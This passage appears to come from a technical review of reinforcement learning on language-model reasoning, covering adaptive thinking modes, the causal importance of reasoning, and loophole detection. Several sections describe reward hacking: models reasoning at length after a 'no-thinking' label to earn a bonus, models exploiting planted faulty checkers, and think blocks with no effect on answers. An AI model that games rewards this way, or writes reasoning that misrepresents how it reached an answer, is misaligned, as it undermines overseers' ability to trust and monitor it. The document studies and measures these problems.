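Convergence on a style made answers less varied. In the first PPO run, the share of questions with at least one right answer in 64 attempts fell slightly, even though a single attempt was more likely to be right. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found a similar narrowing in a much larger model, Qwen2.5 3B, which had fewer ways of solving problems after training in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training and as few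 as 22 afterwards.

Reinforcement learning can standardize details that don't affect the answer. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model only on TinyGSM, it used two kinds of quotation mark around the note in its code until reinforcement learning made it settle on one. Python treats them alike, so the choice couldn't have made the code more accurate. Convergence on a format, including in the composite-reward runs, therefore isn't enough to show that the format earned more reward.

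### Two patterns that both survived

Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 1.5B and taught it two reasoning patterns by supervised fine-tuning on 2,048 examples. The problems use arithmetic that wraps around at 11, like a clock with 11 hours, and each problem relabels the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't rely on ordinary arithmetic. There are two types:

- **Evaluation:** Start with 5, add 9, then multiply by 4. What is the result? (It is 1.)
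- **Inversion:** Start with an unknown number, add 9, then multiply by 4. The result is 1. What was the number? (It was 5.)

Forward reasoning follows the operations in order. This works easily for evaluation, but inversion requires building and solving an equation. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first, which suits inversion but is awkward for evaluation. Both patterns can solve both types of problem, and both involve writing out the steps.

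The fine-tuning examples had two to five operations. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine, rewarding only correct answers. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems.

| Patterns taught | Stage | Evaluation (%) | Inversion (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Before GRPO | 97.1 | 10.7 | 57.0 |
| Forward | After GRPO | 99.3 | 11.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward | Before GRPO | 11.9 | 38.9 | 24.5 |
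| Backward | After GRPO | 11.6 | 96.0 | 50.8 |
| Both | Before GRPO | 64.3 | 27.1 | 47.0 |
| Both | After GRPO | 97.1 | 94.1 | 95.7 |

The model that knew both patterns learned within roughly 40 steps to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion, and it scored 95.7%. Forward reasoning was the better pattern overall, but using it on everything would have scored about 58%. Training therefore does not always converge on the format with the best average.

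GRPO makes this possible by comparing outputs within each group. Suppose a group has four forward and four backward outputs. On an evaluation problem, all the forward outputs might be right and all the backward ones wrong, giving them advantages of 1 and −1. On an inversion problem, two of the backward outputs might be right and everything else wrong, so the average advantage is 0.58 for backward reasoning and −0.58 for forward. The first update favors forward reasoning and the second favors backward, but the model can follow both because the wording of a problem reveals its type.

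When evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training data, the share of forward reasoning settled close to that percentage, with nearly perfect accuracy each time. At 90%, the format counts alone would look much like a collapse, yet the model still used the right pattern for the remaining 10%. The main runs in *Echo Chamber* trained only on GSM8K questions, so even if a model could match patterns to problems in this way, training may have done little to preserve a second style.

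A mix of training questions isn't enough, though. Plain GRPO led Wu and colleagues' models to use long reasoning even on commonsense questions, probably because direct answers were no more accurate there, so the correctness reward didn't push the models back towards them. On inversion problems, the model lost most of its reward when it used the wrong pattern.

The sorting may also depend on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, three of four runs that started with both patterns ended with an average reward of 51% to 54%, compared with 96% to 98% at the normal rate. Models with only one pattern mostly ended between 48% and 60%, so these three runs may have ended up using a single pattern. The paper gives only their rewards, and other kinds of training failure could produce similar scores.

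Real reasoning tasks involve more than two patterns and two types of problem. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) grouped a model's solutions to 50 training questions by structure and found that RLVR narrowed them to a few recurring structures, but not to a single one.

### When one of the styles has no working

All the output styles in *Echo Chamber* and *Select and Improve* include reasoning steps, so these experiments show how training selects between ways of reasoning but can't show whether it would select outputs with no reasoning. In the TinyGSM style, the model couldn't drop its reasoning and keep the answer, because the answer is computed only when Python runs the code.

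In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to say whether a list of 50 two-valued entries contains an odd or even number of a given value. A quarter of the training examples showed a running result after each entry, and the rest gave only the final answer. The models learned to solve the problem when they wrote out the steps, but could only guess when they didn't. When always made to choose the most likely token, they gave a short answer and were right about half the time. Reinforcement learning quickly raised their accuracy to 100%, and their outputs grew to the length of the worked examples.

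The reason is easiest to see in the simplest algorithm they used, which discards wrong outputs and trains on the rest. Out of 100 outputs, 25 show working and are right. The other 75 are guesses, of which about 37.5 are right. Outputs with working therefore make up 40% of those the model trains on. If the model copies that proportion, the share rises to 57% in the following round, then 73% and 84%.

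Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions, only 5% of which had reasoning between the thinking markers; the rest had nothing there. The reward was for correctness and consistency with the data's format. At first the model mostly left the space between the markers empty, but during GRPO it learned to write out its reasoning there, and it soon matched a model fine-tuned only on full solutions. Here training led the model to skip its reasoning less often, on a task where reasoning makes a large difference to accuracy.

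Reinforcement learning could amplify the long method only because the model had already learned it from the few worked examples. When the task was multiplying seven-digit numbers and 10% of examples showed working, the model failed to learn the long method in all three attempts, so reinforcement learning had nothing useful to amplify.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's written reasoning shorter than any in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right symbol within 256 tokens. Writing out every step of the harder problems would have exceeded that limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved many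 of them by combining several rules into a single written step. How readily it found these combinations depended on how the pretraining data had chained the individual steps.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new patterns of this kind, but their setup didn't require the model to shorten its working to fit a limit. In the rewriting task, the model left out intermediate lines and still produced mostly valid steps, which Abdulsalam and colleagues could confirm because they knew every rule. In ordinary-language reasoning, a valid shortcut is much harder to tell from a missing argument.

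## Reasoning that continues under a no-thinking label

Long reasoning takes time and computation, even on questions that don't need it. Some developers therefore build models with two modes, one that thinks at length before answering and one that answers directly. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists eight such models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3. Several research teams have tried to train a model to choose the mode itself, using reinforcement learning that rewards a correct answer more when the model skips thinking.

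In most of these experiments, the prompt ends with an opening think tag, and the response is labeled by the first token the model writes. If that token is the closing think tag, the think block is empty and the response counts as no-thinking. Otherwise, it counts as thinking. Later tokens don't affect the label, so the model can close the think block immediately, reason for thousands of tokens after it and still receive the higher reward.

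A no-thinking response usually contains some working, even when the model has not just moved its long reasoning outside the think block. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows a 7B model solving a problem about two cars in three numbered steps and 222 tokens. The original model used 3,303 tokens on the same problem, most of them in the think block. The no-thinking mode is meant to remove false starts, doubts and repeated checks, and keep a short worked solution.

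### A bonus for the label

In *Learning When to Think*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with small models that DeepSeek-AI had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. These models normally reason before every answer. They found that adding an ellipsis after the opening think tag sometimes made the models close the thinking block immediately. For the 1.5B model, this cut the average response on five mathematics benchmarks from 10,633 to 7,453 tokens and lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 44.2%. However, the model skipped its reasoning roughly as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

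Their training method, AutoThink, uses reinforcement learning to link the choice to difficulty. Its basic reward is:

| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| No-thinking | 2 | −1 |

On a given question, thinking earns an average reward equal to its accuracy, and no-thinking earns three times its accuracy, minus 1. When thinking is right 90% of the time, no-thinking earns more if it is right at least 64% of the time. On a question that thinking gets right 30% of the time, no-thinking would have to be right more than 43% of the time to earn more, so the reward favours thinking on hard questions.

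That argument depends on the model reasoning by different amounts under the two labels. If it reasons equally well under both and is right 90% of the time, its average reward is 0.9 with the thinking label and 1.7 with the no-thinking label. Reasoning under the no-thinking label earns more reward whenever the model is right more than half the time, and it avoids the loss of accuracy that was supposed to discourage the model from skipping its reasoning.

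### Long reasoning after the closing tag

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the models released by Tu and colleagues continued to reason under a no-thinking label. On AIME 2024, the AutoThink model from the first stage of training labelled 22.8% of its responses as no-thinking. Those responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses.

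In one example, the problem asks how many minutes Aya's nine-kilometre morning walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The model's first token was the closing think tag, so the response counted as no-thinking. The model then reasoned at length, with the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", wrote a second closing think tag, and presented a solution with the correct answer, 204. Apart from the extra tag at the beginning, this is an ordinary think-then-answer response, but its no-thinking label means it would score 2 instead of 1 under the AutoThink reward.

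An average of 10,845 tokens could partly reflect a few responses that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. But another test by Tu and colleagues also suggests that training had taught the model to reason outside the think block. They gave the fully trained 1.5B model a prompt that forced it into no-thinking mode. On AIME 2024, it still wrote 8,668 tokens on average, compared with 9,514 when it could choose whether to use the think block, and its accuracy fell only from 34.6% to 32.7%. Before training, a no-thinking prompt had cut the model's average response from 17,322 to 5,793 tokens and its accuracy from 27.5% to 15.8%.

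Gan and colleagues also trained a model with the basic reward alone and tracked the share of its no-thinking responses that contained words typical of long reasoning, such as "Wait". Averaged across three benchmarks, this share rose from 3.9% at step 100 to 17.9% at step 300 and 94.2% at step 500. The no-thinking responses to the training questions also became much longer.

These results are evidence against a general preference for not reasoning. The reward gave an extra point for a correct answer under the no-thinking label, a much more direct incentive to skip reasoning than anything in Sanyal and colleagues' composite reward, which gave every accepted layout the same score. The model dropped the thinking label, which lost it no reward, but kept reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. *Logic-RL* also found reasoning inside the answer tags, but here the response lengths show that a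 large amount of reasoning moved there.

However, all these models had already learned to reason at length, and a model without that habit might have learned to give short answers instead. Zhu and Li mention studies in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned even when explicitly told to skip to the answer, while models trained only by imitation consistently followed the instruction. The distilled models had been trained only by imitation before reinforcement learning, so they probably began with a fairly clear difference between the thinking and no-thinking modes, which reinforcement learning then reduced.

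With the same basic reward, Tu and colleagues' model instead converged quickly on the thinking label, perhaps because its no-thinking answers weren't yet accurate enough to earn the bonus. Their first stage may also have been too short for hidden reasoning to become common, since it lasted 220 steps and hidden reasoning became common in Gan and colleagues' run only after step 300. The runs also differed in batch size and maximum response length, which may have contributed to the different results.

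### AutoThink's three stages

AutoThink prevents the early convergence by adjusting the reward according to how common each label is. Ada-GRPO makes a similar adjustment within each group of outputs, while AutoThink makes it across the whole batch. If 75% of the responses in a batch use thinking, a correct answer with thinking gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, and a wrong one gets −0.5 instead of 0. If 75% are no-thinking responses, a correct answer without thinking gets 1 instead of 2, and a wrong one gets −1.5 instead of −1.

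The training target is an even split between the two labels in each batch, however difficult the questions are. This keeps both labels in use, but it may have encouraged the model to reason under the no-thinking label. When many questions in a batch need long reasoning, that is the only way to meet the target without losing accuracy.

The second stage returns to the basic reward and allows longer responses. The third adds a small length adjustment that favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. A right answer that is two standard deviations longer than the average right answer loses about 0.1 points, far less than the extra point for the no-thinking label. Even so, Gan and colleagues found that no-thinking responses on AIME 2024 shrank from 7,870 tokens after the second stage to 4,537 after the third. The adjustment probably matters most when all the responses to a question are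 right and have the same label, because the rewards compared in GRPO then differ only by length.

None of the stages checks what follows the closing tag. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the hidden reasoning as reward hacking. The hidden reasoning also complicates their finding that the trained model thinks more often on harder questions, because they measured thinking by the label. On MATH-500 at least, responses with different labels did differ in length. No-thinking responses from the final 1.5B model averaged 1,592 tokens and were right 90.1% of the time, while thinking responses averaged 5,090 tokens and were right 56.4% of the time.

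### AdaptThink's smaller bonus

Zhang and colleagues give the no-thinking label a much smaller bonus. For each response, the training signal is:

advantage = correctness (1 or 0) + 0.05 for no-thinking − the original model's accuracy on the question

The bonus favours no-thinking only on questions where its accuracy is less than 5 percentage points below that of thinking. The original models almost never close the think block immediately, so Zhang and colleagues force them to do so in half of the training samples. This also ensures that both modes are always available for comparison during training.

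A larger bonus made the 1.5B model choose no-thinking more often and lowered its accuracy. On AIME 2024, raising the bonus from 0 to 0.1 increased the no-thinking share from 0.2% to 83.5%, shortened the average response from 9,279 to 5,301 tokens, and reduced accuracy from 34.8% to 26.7%. The model therefore gave up some useful reasoning, but it must also have kept a good deal, because the original model wrote only 2,190 tokens and scored 14.0% when Zhang and colleagues forced it not to think.

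They looked for hidden reasoning by searching the no-thinking responses for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The share of responses containing such words rose from 0.9% before training to 4.2% afterwards for the 7B model, and fell from 8.2% to 7.9% for the 1.5B model. The problem seems small from these results, but the test questions included GSM8K and MATH-500, where a short solution is often enough. On AIME 2024, Gan and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's no-thinking responses averaged 4,076 tokens.

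Gan and colleagues also tested a version with no bonus for the label, and its no-thinking responses on AIME 2024 still averaged 5,468 tokens, so the bonus can't explain their length. A more likely cause is the forced samples, which begin with an empty think block and earn a reward when the answer is right. Longer solutions to hard questions are more likely to be right, so the correctness reward would teach the model to reason after the empty block. The bonus then affects how often the model chooses to start with one.

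According to Gan and colleagues, AdaptThink also applies a single token limit to all no-thinking responses. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a limit in their paper. They propose giving hidden thinking a reward of zero as a possible future remedy.

A single token limit for all questions could miss hidden reasoning on easy questions and reject direct solutions to hard ones. Suppose a short solution to an easy question takes 150 tokens, and hidden reasoning brings it to 700, while a hard question needs 900 tokens for a solution without any false starts. A limit of 800 would make both errors. Raising it enough to allow the hard solution would still not catch the hidden reasoning on the easy question.

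### Thinkless and its supervised start

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) taught a 1.5B model what short answers and thinking responses should each contain before letting it choose between them. The model begins every response with one of two new tokens, one for short answers and one for thinking. In the supervised stage, it learned from pairs of responses to the same question, a long one generated by DeepSeek-R1 and a short one generated by a small Qwen mathematics model.

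In the reinforcement learning stage, a right answer received a reward of 1 in short mode and slightly less in thinking mode, while a wrong answer in either mode received −1. With plain GRPO, the model almost stopped thinking. Within 120 steps, the number of long responses fell below 10 out of the 1,024 in each step.

Fang and colleagues trace this to the way GRPO averages over tokens. The mode token has a weight of about 1/400 in a 400-token response and about 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token response. For advantages of the same size, the update therefore changes the probability of the short-mode token about 25 times as strongly. Their modified algorithm gives the mode token a weight of 1/1,000 in every response and averages over the remaining tokens separately. With this change, the model first thought more often, because thinking was more accurate, and then used short mode more as its short answers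 improved.

The separate weight affects which mode the model selects, but it doesn't stop the model from reasoning after the short token. The supervised stage probably does the most to prevent that. The model has seen many short solutions after that token, so it rarely produces long reasoning there for training to reinforce. Similarly, Mule and colleagues' forecasting models kept their explanations when they had first learned from examples.

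Gan and colleagues found less hidden reasoning in Thinkless than in any other method they compared, but they object to the resources needed to train it. They report that its supervised dataset has about 2 million examples, 50 times as many as its reinforcement learning stage, and that much of the text came from the very large DeepSeek-R1. On their benchmarks, Thinkless also used short mode in at most 5% of responses, and never on AIME. Fang and colleagues report that on the easier GSM8K, it used short mode 87% of the time and reduced the average response from 1,919 to 624 tokens, with slightly higher accuracy.

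### A separate limit for each question

Gan and colleagues' own method, TNT, sets the length limit for each question using the model's thinking responses to that question. Each of these has a think block followed by a solution. The solution normally leaves out the false starts, so its length is a rough guide to how much text a genuine no-thinking response needs. TNT sets the limit at twice the average solution length, or at 1,000 tokens if the model produced no thinking responses to the question.

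A thinking response earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A no-thinking response within the limit earns 2 if right and −1 if wrong, as in AutoThink. A no-thinking response above the limit earns −2 whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, four of them with thinking. The solutions in those four have 350, 380, 420 and 450 tokens. They average 400, so the limit for no-thinking responses is 800. The table compares the basic reward with TNT's, using the standard GRPO formula for the advantages.

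| Response | Number | Basic reward | Advantage | TNT reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, right | 3 | 1 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Thinking, wrong | 1 | 0 | −0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| No-thinking, 600 tokens, right | 1 | 2 | 1.24 | 2 | 1.41 |
| No-thinking, 500 tokens, wrong | 1 | −1 | −1.46 | −1 | −0.71 |
| No-thinking, 6,000 tokens, right | 1 | 2 | 1.24 | −2 | −1.41 |
| No-thinking, 7,000 tokens, wrong | 1 | −1 | −1.46 | −2 | −1.41 |

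With the basic reward, the correct answer with 6,000 tokens of hidden reasoning ties for the highest advantage. The update counts every token equally, so this response contributes ten times as many reinforced tokens as the 600-token one. With TNT, the same response has the lowest advantage in the group, below even a wrong answer without hidden reasoning. If the model needs 6,000 tokens for this question, it does better under TNT to put them in the think block.

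The method relies on the solutions containing no long reasoning, but some do. Zhang and colleagues had measured the same distilled models before training. In the 7B model, the solutions after the think block averaged 321 tokens, and 0.7% contained words typical of long reasoning. In the 1.5B model, they averaged 1,799 tokens, and 9.5% contained such words. Doubling the 1.5B model's average would give a limit of about 3,600 tokens, which leaves room for plenty of hidden reasoning. In principle, a model could also raise its own limit by writing longer solutions after thinking, but training doesn't directly encourage this because thinking responses get no extra reward for it.

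### Accuracy, length and remaining exploits

Gan and colleagues tested the methods on five difficult mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Olympiad. All the models in the table started from the same distilled 1.5B model. The last two columns cover only responses with the no-thinking label.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens | No-thinking share on Olympiad (%) | Average no-thinking tokens |
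|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.0 | 12,736 | 0 | – |
| Thinkless | 36.1 | 8,373 | 2.8 | 402 |
| AdaptThink (bonus of 0.05) | 36.1 | 5,104 | 72.3 | 2,281 |
| AutoThink, first stage | 34.5 | 8,140 | 37.3 | 5,876 |
| AutoThink, final stage | 40.0 | 6,352 | 46.8 | 2,570 |
| TNT | 41.0 | 5,893 | 20.7 | 837 |

TNT improved accuracy by 4 points and reduced average response length by 54%. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 46.2%, but that is roughly the share of tokens that remained.) With a 7B model, TNT raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.2% and cut length by 52%. With DeepScaleR 1.5B, which had already received extra training in mathematics, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 43.5% and length fell by 41%.

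To estimate how much hidden reasoning remained, Gan and colleagues again searched the no-thinking responses for words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check". On every benchmark, fewer than 10% of the 1.5B TNT model's responses contained such a word. The rate was even lower for Thinkless, higher for AdaptThink and highest for AutoThink. At step 500 of the comparison with the basic reward, the rate was 5.1% with TNT's limit and 94.2% without it.

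Such a search can miss long reasoning that uses other words and can count a brief check as hidden thinking. Shorter responses are also less likely to include any of the words, so a length limit alone lowers the rate somewhat. But TNT's reward doesn't penalise the words, so training gave the model no direct reason to avoid them while continuing to reason. The drop to an average of 837 tokens also makes reasoning on the scale of AutoThink's first stage unlikely.

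On the hardest questions, TNT reduced token use mostly by shortening the responses that included thinking, rather than by skipping the think block. On AIME 2024, only 1.7% of its responses had the no-thinking label, yet the average response fell from 16,865 to 8,537 tokens. One likely reason is that training limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, and a response that reached the limit before giving an answer received no reward. Zhang and colleagues observed the same effect with plain GRPO, which shortened responses on MATH-500 to about 3,500 tokens although the model never used the no-thinking mode.

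## Reasoning that is written but does not affect the answer

Counting tokens can reveal long reasoning under a no-thinking label, but it can't show whether a model would have given the same answer without a full, correctly placed think block. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this before and after training. They found that rewarding correct answers often left models with think blocks that had almost no effect on their answers.

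### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the think block after its first token, then after its second, and so on to the end. At each cut they force the model to answer, and record the probability it gives to the answer it originally reached. They then compare that probability with the one after the full think block:

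causal importance = average over all cuts of JS(probability at the cut, probability after the full block)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 2, its maximum is 1. For probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½ × (H(*p*) + H(*q*)), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

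The table applies this to the pen question (7 packs of 12 pens, minus 15), with made-up probabilities and four cuts instead of one per token. Both models write the same think block and answer 69, but only one model's answer depends on the reasoning in that block.

| Reasoning kept | Needs the working: probability of 69 | Divergence | Doesn't need it: probability of 69 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
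| 7 packs of 12 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 7 packs of 12 make 84 pens. | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 7 packs of 12 make 84 pens. 84 − 15 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 7 packs of 12 make 84 pens. 84 − 15 = 69. | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Causal importance | | 0.22 | | 0.02 |

The score also depends on where in the block the work happens. If the model whose answer depends on its working added four more passages of checking after reaching 69, its score would halve to 0.11, even though the early steps would matter just as much. A low score can therefore mean that the model could have given its answer from the start, or that it kept writing long after reaching the answer.

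Sufficiency measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete any exact copy of the answer from the think block and give the rest to a verifier, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. For example, the verifier can get to 69 without the question if the reasoning is "7 packs of 12 make 84 pens. 84 − 15 =", but not if it is "multiply the packs by the pens in each, then subtract".

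This test is lenient. A think block that only copied the question would pass, since the verifier could solve the problem from the copy. A score near zero is more informative than a high one, because it means the reasoning contains very little that a reader could check.

### Forty tasks, one small model

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 3B, an instruction-following model not yet trained on this kind of reasoning. Yu and colleagues took 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the solutions. The tasks include geometry, small sudokus, positions from the board game Go and rotating a grid of numbers. They favoured tasks that the model sometimes solved and that had more than two possible answers.

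GRPO training used 20,000 examples per task and eight outputs per question. The model was prompted to write a think block and then an answer block, and the reward depended on the answer.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17, so training did not consistently raise or lower either measure. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks with low starting values tended to have low final values, with a rank correlation between start and finish of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, so reasoning that was vague before training usually stayed vague.

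Some of the final think blocks contain no reasoning that could lead to an answer. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells, Qwen's entire reasoning was one sentence about needing to find the right numbers. Llama 3.2 3B's final think block on the same task said "reasoning process here", which it had copied from the prompt's description of the format. A year earlier, *Logic-RL* had reported the use of almost the same phrase as an exploit.

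Sufficiency and causal importance both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all 40 tasks, larger accuracy gains were associated with larger gains in sufficiency (a rank correlation of 0.57) but not clearly with gains in causal importance (0.17, which could easily be chance).

The exact threshold probably doesn't mean much. When the researchers trained on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, yet causal importance also rose, from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.42. Whether a task needs written steps probably matters more than the size of the accuracy gain.

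The pattern was similar in other models. Qwen2.5 1.5B ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while the 7B version ended with higher sufficiency on more of them. Yu and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO on five tasks and found the reasoning just as uninformative, so the details of GRPO's averaging are unlikely to be the cause.

### Training the same model to answer directly

If a model doesn't use its reasoning, it should learn just as well without any. Yu and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with a prompt that opened the answer block right after the question, so the model couldn't reason first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished an average of 5.3 points behind the one trained to answer directly. On the remaining tasks, it finished 18 points ahead.

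This is the paper's best evidence that low causal importance reflects unused reasoning and not just long-winded checking. It also suggests that training doesn't correct such reasoning because the correctness reward can't favour steps that don't affect the answer, as with the forecasting model whose output shrank to nine tokens.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Jigsaw-R1*, made the same comparison with models that take images as well as text. They cut a photograph into pieces, shuffled them and asked the model where one piece belonged relative to another. With two pieces, there are only two possible answers. One version of each model had to write a think block and an answer block to earn the format reward, and the other just answered. The table gives accuracy after GRPO on two-piece puzzles and average accuracy on four other sets of image questions.

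| Model | Puzzles, thinking (%) | Puzzles, direct (%) | Other tasks, thinking (%) | Other tasks, direct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 97.8 | 98.9 | 72.0 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 96.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 70.3 | 98.6 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| InternVL2.5 2B | 99.3 | 99.3 | 56.7 | 71.0 |

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the direct versions trained for 2,000 steps and the thinking versions for 1,000. But the extra steps can't fully explain the difference, since all four models did better on the other tasks when answering directly before any puzzle training than they did when thinking after that training.

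InternVL's think blocks shrank until they often held only the answer. Qwen2.5-VL 3B kept writing out steps, but when Wang, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare them with the answers, the steps and answers became less consistent as accuracy rose. This growing mismatch is fairly direct evidence that the model wasn't using its written reasoning, provided GPT-4.1 judged the cases well.

### Can training make the reasoning matter?

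When a model's answer doesn't depend on its written reasoning, the task might not benefit from written steps, or the model might not yet know how to write helpful ones. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and fine-tuned Qwen on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the examples as if teaching a student, and the fine-tuning covered only the reasoning, not the final answer. The figures below are approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning.

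| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Even two examples made a difference. Written steps could evidently help on these tasks, but reinforcement learning alone hadn't produced steps that did.

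Supervised training before reinforcement learning didn't help in *Jigsaw-R1*. Qwen2.5-VL 3B averaged 58.9% on the other visual tasks with it and 60.9% with reinforcement learning alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues built their training examples by sampling reasoning and keeping the samples that led to correct answers, which may have taught the model less than o3-mini's explanations. They also measured only accuracy, so the answers could have come to depend more on the reasoning without their noticing.

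The other repair needs no worked examples. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward, with the same weight as correctness. To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten points in each think block instead of at every token. Rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward. In repeat runs with causal importance, accuracy rose more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward but caught up by the end.

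A model could have earned the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its think block. To rule this out, the researchers used a stricter version of the measure that also deletes paraphrases of the question, and the scores still rose.

The extra rewards don't make the reasoning correct, though. In one output, a model trained for sufficiency works out that a string needs 10 swaps under either of two patterns, then answers −1 on the grounds that the two numbers are equal. Worked examples raised accuracy while these rewards left it unchanged, perhaps because the rewards encourage a model to write down steps and depend on them but don't teach it better ones.

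*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a related method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The method needs neither labelled answers nor a second model to judge the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar report that it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

### Early answers as a sign of an exploited loophole

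A model may also ignore its reasoning because it has found an easier way to earn the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called TRACE. The test cuts the reasoning off at several percentages of its length, makes the model answer at each cut, and plots the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept. The score is the area under this curve, so it is high when a small part of the reasoning is enough to earn the reward.

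In the pen example, a plain average over the four cuts gives about 0.68 for the model that needs its working and 0.96 for the one that doesn't. A high TRACE score roughly corresponds to low causal importance, except that TRACE tracks the reward and not the model's original answer. This difference matters when many different answers exploit the same loophole.

The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks:

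- **Leaked answer:** The prompt contained the right answer disguised as the problem's ID number or, in programming, a hint with the solution.
- **Faulty checker:** The reward also accepted any negative number or, in programming, any code containing the word "else".

Models trained with the faulty mathematics checker learned to write ordinary working and put a minus sign in front of the result, so reading the working would reveal very little. TRACE detected the exploit because the models also gave negative answers when forced to stop working early.

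TRACE flags a response if the response's score is higher than the original model's average. Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were exploits with the share of exploits that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the larger model about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

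The reader did better when using the exploit took some work. If the leaked answer was a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to write out the calculation, and a 72-billion-parameter reader could detect the exploit.

A high TRACE score doesn't prove that a model has exploited anything. A model can also reach the correct answer early because the question is easy, or keep writing after the answer is clear. Wang, Joshi and colleagues noticed that models came to rely less on their reasoning after training on questions with few possible answers, including knights-and-knaves puzzles, which is a reason for some caution about the long think blocks in *Logic-RL*. TRACE also works only when there is reasoning to cut short. The researchers had to leave out one 1.5-billion-parameter model because it exploited the programming checker without writing any reasoning.

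They caution that penalizing high scores might not solve the problem, because a model might learn to give the exploited answer only after its full reasoning. Rewarding causal importance carries a similar risk, since a model could raise its score by getting its early answers wrong. In Yu and colleagues' runs, sufficiency rose along with causal importance, which is some evidence that this was not happening.

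### Correct answers without a valid derivation

Reasoning can influence an answer and still fail to justify it. In one of the outputs that Yu and colleagues print from the MATH run, the model finds the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. After training, the model describes it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which happens to have the same area.

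In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on correct answers. Four annotators sorted 131 flaws in correct solutions into six kinds. Most were gaps in rigour, such as dividing by a quantity without checking that it isn't zero, or testing a few cases and claiming a general rule. In 21 cases, the model wrote some confused steps and then gave the right expression without deriving it, which the researchers call a Miracle Step.

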